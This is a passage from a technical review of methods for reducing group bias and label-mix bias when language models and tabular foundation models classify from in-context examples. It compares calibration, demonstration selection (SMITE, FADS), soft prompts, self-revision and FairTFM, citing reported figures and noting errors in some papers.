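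Calibration that aims for an even split between labels leaves their true shares out of the label-shift formula. This is harmless only if the labels are equally common. A bank that knows its repayment rate can add that rate back into the formula.

Domain-context calibration has the same weakness. Fei and colleagues give the example of medical notes, whose vocabulary leads a model to expect "sick" more often than "healthy". If the notes come from a hospital ward, that expectation is probably right, since most of the patients there probably are sick.

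With labelled cases, a bank can also tune how much of the correction to apply. Zhou and colleagues multiply the estimated preference by a strength, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction, and choose the value that gives the best accuracy on labelled data. This raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy only from 74.3% to 75.3%, but its accuracy on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, rose from 68.6% to 74.3%. About two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are true paraphrases, so a full correction towards an even split may have been too strong. The labelled cases need to have the same label mix as the population, or the tuning will fit the wrong base rate.

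### One correction for two groups

A single correction also can't target a gap between groups. Suppose a prompt leads a model to double the odds of approval for group A, so that two people with identical files get different odds. Calibration then halves everyone's odds:

| Pair with identical files | Odds before (A, B) | Verdicts before | Odds after (A, B) | Verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
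| Weaker files | 1.8, 0.9 | approve, refuse | 0.9, 0.45 | refuse, refuse |
| Stronger files | 3.0, 1.5 | approve, approve | 1.5, 0.75 | approve, refuse |

Group A's odds are still twice group B's. The correction moved the unequal treatment from the weaker pair to the stronger one. The statistical parity difference may rise or fall, depending on how many applicants are near the new threshold. None of the four calibration papers measured differences between demographic groups.

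A bank could estimate a separate preference for each group, but batch calibration would then push both groups' average probabilities towards an even split, even if their true repayment rates differed. The bank would also have to use each applicant's group in the decision, which the law may forbid.

### Choosing examples for fairness

Other methods change the demonstrations and check how this affects each group's decisions. Hu and colleagues use a genetic search, FCG, to look for one good set. *SMITE* (Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty, 2025) chooses a new set for every batch of 20 people.

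For each person in the batch, SMITE finds the 15 most similar labelled records of the same sex. The closest record becomes a stand-in for that person. Since its outcome is known, the 20 stand-ins can serve as a test set. The demonstrations come from the remaining records, starting with the second closest for each person. In every round, SMITE tests each person's small set of examples separately on the stand-ins, and adds another example to the set that does worst. It also tests all the sets combined. After ten rounds, it keeps the combination with the lowest

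error = ½ × share of wrong predictions + ½ × statistical parity difference

The tests used Adult and Compas, with sex as the protected attribute. These are the parity differences, averaged over four models (Llama 3 70B, Mixtral, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4o-mini):

| Demonstrations | Adult | Compas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Random | 0.243 | 0.223 |
| Closest record for each person | 0.191 | 0.221 |
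| SMITE | 0.158 | 0.186 |

SMITE had the lowest parity difference with every model on both datasets. The paper also claims that SMITE was the most accurate throughout, but on Adult, simply using the closest records was more accurate for Llama (77.4% against 75.8%) and Mixtral. The paper also gives a wrong headline figure for Llama on Adult, where it reports that combined error fell from 0.246 with random examples to 0.148. The 0.148 is only the parity difference, and the formula gives a combined error of 0.195.

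SMITE doesn't need label probabilities, so it works with models that return only text. It does need many labelled records that include each person's group and, if implemented as written, about 210 test calls per batch. Its fairness estimates are noisy, because one changed prediction among ten women moves their approval rate by ten percentage points. An applicant's verdict can also depend on who else is in the batch.

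FADS, from *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, sorts labelled images into 64 clusters and keeps the clusters where the four combinations of group and diagnosis are about equally common. It then picks an equal number of images from each combination, choosing those most similar to the patient's. This makes the group outcome gap zero for one chosen attribute.

The main test used eight demonstrations to help Qwen2.5-VL-7B detect glaucoma in eye images. Disparity here means the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy, in percentage points:

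| Selection | Accuracy | Gender | Race | Ethnicity | Average disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 64.9% | 5.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Random | 65.0% | 4.1 | 5.6 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| Most similar | 65.3% | 3.2 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| One from each of eight clusters | 64.7% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 6.1 |
| FADS | 66.4% | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

FADS improved on random selection by only 0.3 points on average, and its racial disparity was the highest of the four selection methods. A second table for the same setting lists the gender and race figures for FADS that the main table lists for similarity selection, so at least one table must be wrong. The results show that demonstrations can reduce disparities in accuracy, but they are weak evidence that FADS reduces them more than random selection does.

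### When selection aims only at accuracy

Most methods for choosing demonstrations ignore fairness. In *The Silent Amplifier* (AAAI 2026), Guo, Gao and colleagues tested how these methods affect bias when models have to recognise anger, fear, joy or sadness in sentences about men and women. They chose examples at random, by similarity to the case, by perplexity (how improbable a text is according to the model), and by a method that looks for examples similar to the case but different from one another.

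They measured the largest difference between the sexes in recall for any of the four emotions. These are averages over four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights:

| Selection | Accuracy | Recall gap, average draw | Recall gap, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Perplexity | 83% | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Similarity | 87% | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Similarity and variety | 90% | 0.13 | 0.30 |

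More accurate methods of choosing examples were not always less biased. Choosing examples by perplexity was slightly more accurate than choosing them at random but had a larger average gap, although the most accurate method had the smallest gap.

Guo and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can amplify bias compared with a prompt that has none. They base this on the worst result across several random draws, which tends to be worse when results vary more, even if the average stays the same. The worst cases still matter to anyone who uses a single fixed prompt. In one, OPT-6.7B recognised sadness in 88% of the sad sentences about women and 42% of those about men, compared with 52% and 68% without demonstrations.

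Balancing the examples by gender hardly helped. In OPT-6.7B, the average recall gap was 0.17 with balanced examples and 0.18 with random ones. The researchers proposed ReBE, which adds a few trainable vectors to the start of the prompt. Training pulls together the model's representations of sentences that express the same emotion about different sexes, and pushes apart those that express different emotions about the same sex. With random examples, ReBE reduced the gap to 0.15 but lowered accuracy from 81% to 78%. When examples were chosen for similarity and variety, the gap was 0.14 without ReBE and 0.12 with it, and accuracy was 87% in both cases. ReBE requires access to the model's internals and several hundred labelled sentences with known gender. It addresses associations between gender and emotion, not the label mix.

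### Four ways to reach equal approval rates

Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Amazon, compared four remedies in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*. They tested each one on Adult, German Credit and two newer census datasets, with gender as the protected attribute.

- **Prompt optimisation.** A language model writes a one-sentence fairness instruction, sees the resulting approval rates for men and women, and tries again, for 100 rounds.
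- **Soft prompts.** An algorithm trains 50 vectors at the start of the prompt, with a penalty for any difference between the sexes in the average probability of the favourable label.
- **Example selection.** Each person gets demonstrations of similar people of the same sex. The researchers set the share of favourable labels separately for men and women, and tried 36 combinations.
- **Self-revision.** The model makes 40 predictions, compares the approval rates and changes some borderline verdicts if they differ by more than 15 points.

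They report parity as a ratio, the lower approval rate divided by the higher, so 1 is ideal. The equalized odds ratio compares error rates in a similar way. These are the averages for Mistral 7B over the four datasets:

| Remedy | Accuracy | Parity ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Optimised instruction | 72.0% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Soft prompt | 67.8% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
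| Example selection | 69.8% | 0.95 | 0.76 |

Example selection brought approval rates closest together. The researchers deliberately skewed the examples to offset the model's existing preference, so the method relies on the same mechanism as the bias. With Llama 3 8B on the Adult dataset, raising the share of high earners among the women in the examples eventually made the model favour women over men. Randomly chosen examples produced no such trend, so the skew seems to work only if the examples resemble the case being decided.

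On one of the census datasets, however, example selection raised Mistral's parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99 while its equalized odds ratio fell from 0.89 to 0.59.

Self-revision requires a capable model, so Cherepanova and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet. On the Adult dataset, Claude's parity ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.98, while its accuracy fell from 79% to 73%. On the dataset about public health coverage, revision lowered the parity ratio for both models. Two people with similar files can also get different verdicts, because the model changes only as many verdicts as necessary.

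All these results are probably too favourable. For the first three remedies, the researchers checked accuracy on 50 separate labelled cases, but they measured parity on the test set and then reported the prompts that did well on it. Some of the 36 combinations would look fair on the people in that set by chance.

Soft prompts need access to the model's internals, while the other remedies can work through text alone. Example selection needs records of similar people but not their true outcomes, because the researchers used the model's own zero-shot predictions as labels. Example selection also gives men and women different prompts, so a bank would have to use each applicant's sex openly. All four remedies aim at statistical parity, not equal error rates.

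### Models built for tables

A simple correction works for TabPFN and similar models. In *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026) moved TabPFN-2.5's decision threshold from 50% to the rare label's share of the examples. If 10% of the examples are fraud, the system flags every case with a predicted fraud probability above 10%.

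They compared this with other corrections on 11 datasets, where the rare label made up 5% to 30% of the examples:

| Correction | Average recall | Recall for the worse-recognised label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.446 |
| Moving the threshold | 0.793 | 0.729 |
| Removing common examples until even | 0.779 | 0.737 |
| Adding artificial rare examples | 0.691 | 0.407 |
| Repeating rare examples | 0.621 | 0.259 |

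Repeating rare examples did more harm here than in Abdullah's tests. McDowell and colleagues think TabPFN fits the repeated records too closely and so recognises a new case only if it is almost identical to one of them.

Moving the threshold takes only the model's probabilities and the label counts. It works for TabPFN because its probabilities shift predictably with the label mix. Laubrock's tests showed that language models respond to base rates less regularly, so the size of the correction they need has to be measured.

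The tests used equal numbers of both labels, which favours a lower threshold. In a real population with 10% fraud, a 10% threshold minimises total cost only if missing a fraud costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A bank that knows its costs can use them to set the threshold instead. The correction also doesn't adjust for differences between groups, so a gap between men and women can remain.

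*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* addresses that gap with a model called FairTFM. During training, each practice task treats a randomly chosen column as the protected attribute. One part of the model predicts the outcome and another tries to predict the protected attribute. The sign of the second part's training signal is reversed before it reaches the layers both parts share, so those layers learn representations that reveal little about a person's group. A bank using the trained model marks the protected column in its examples and gets a prediction in one step. The bank needs to know the group of each person in the examples, but not the new applicant's group.

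The evaluation covered 120 tasks built from US census data and 12 from other datasets. FairTFM improved fairness measures by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest ordinary model of its kind, and lost 2% to 11% in accuracy. The developers set this trade-off during training, so a bank can't adjust it in the prompt and has to choose among the versions they provide.
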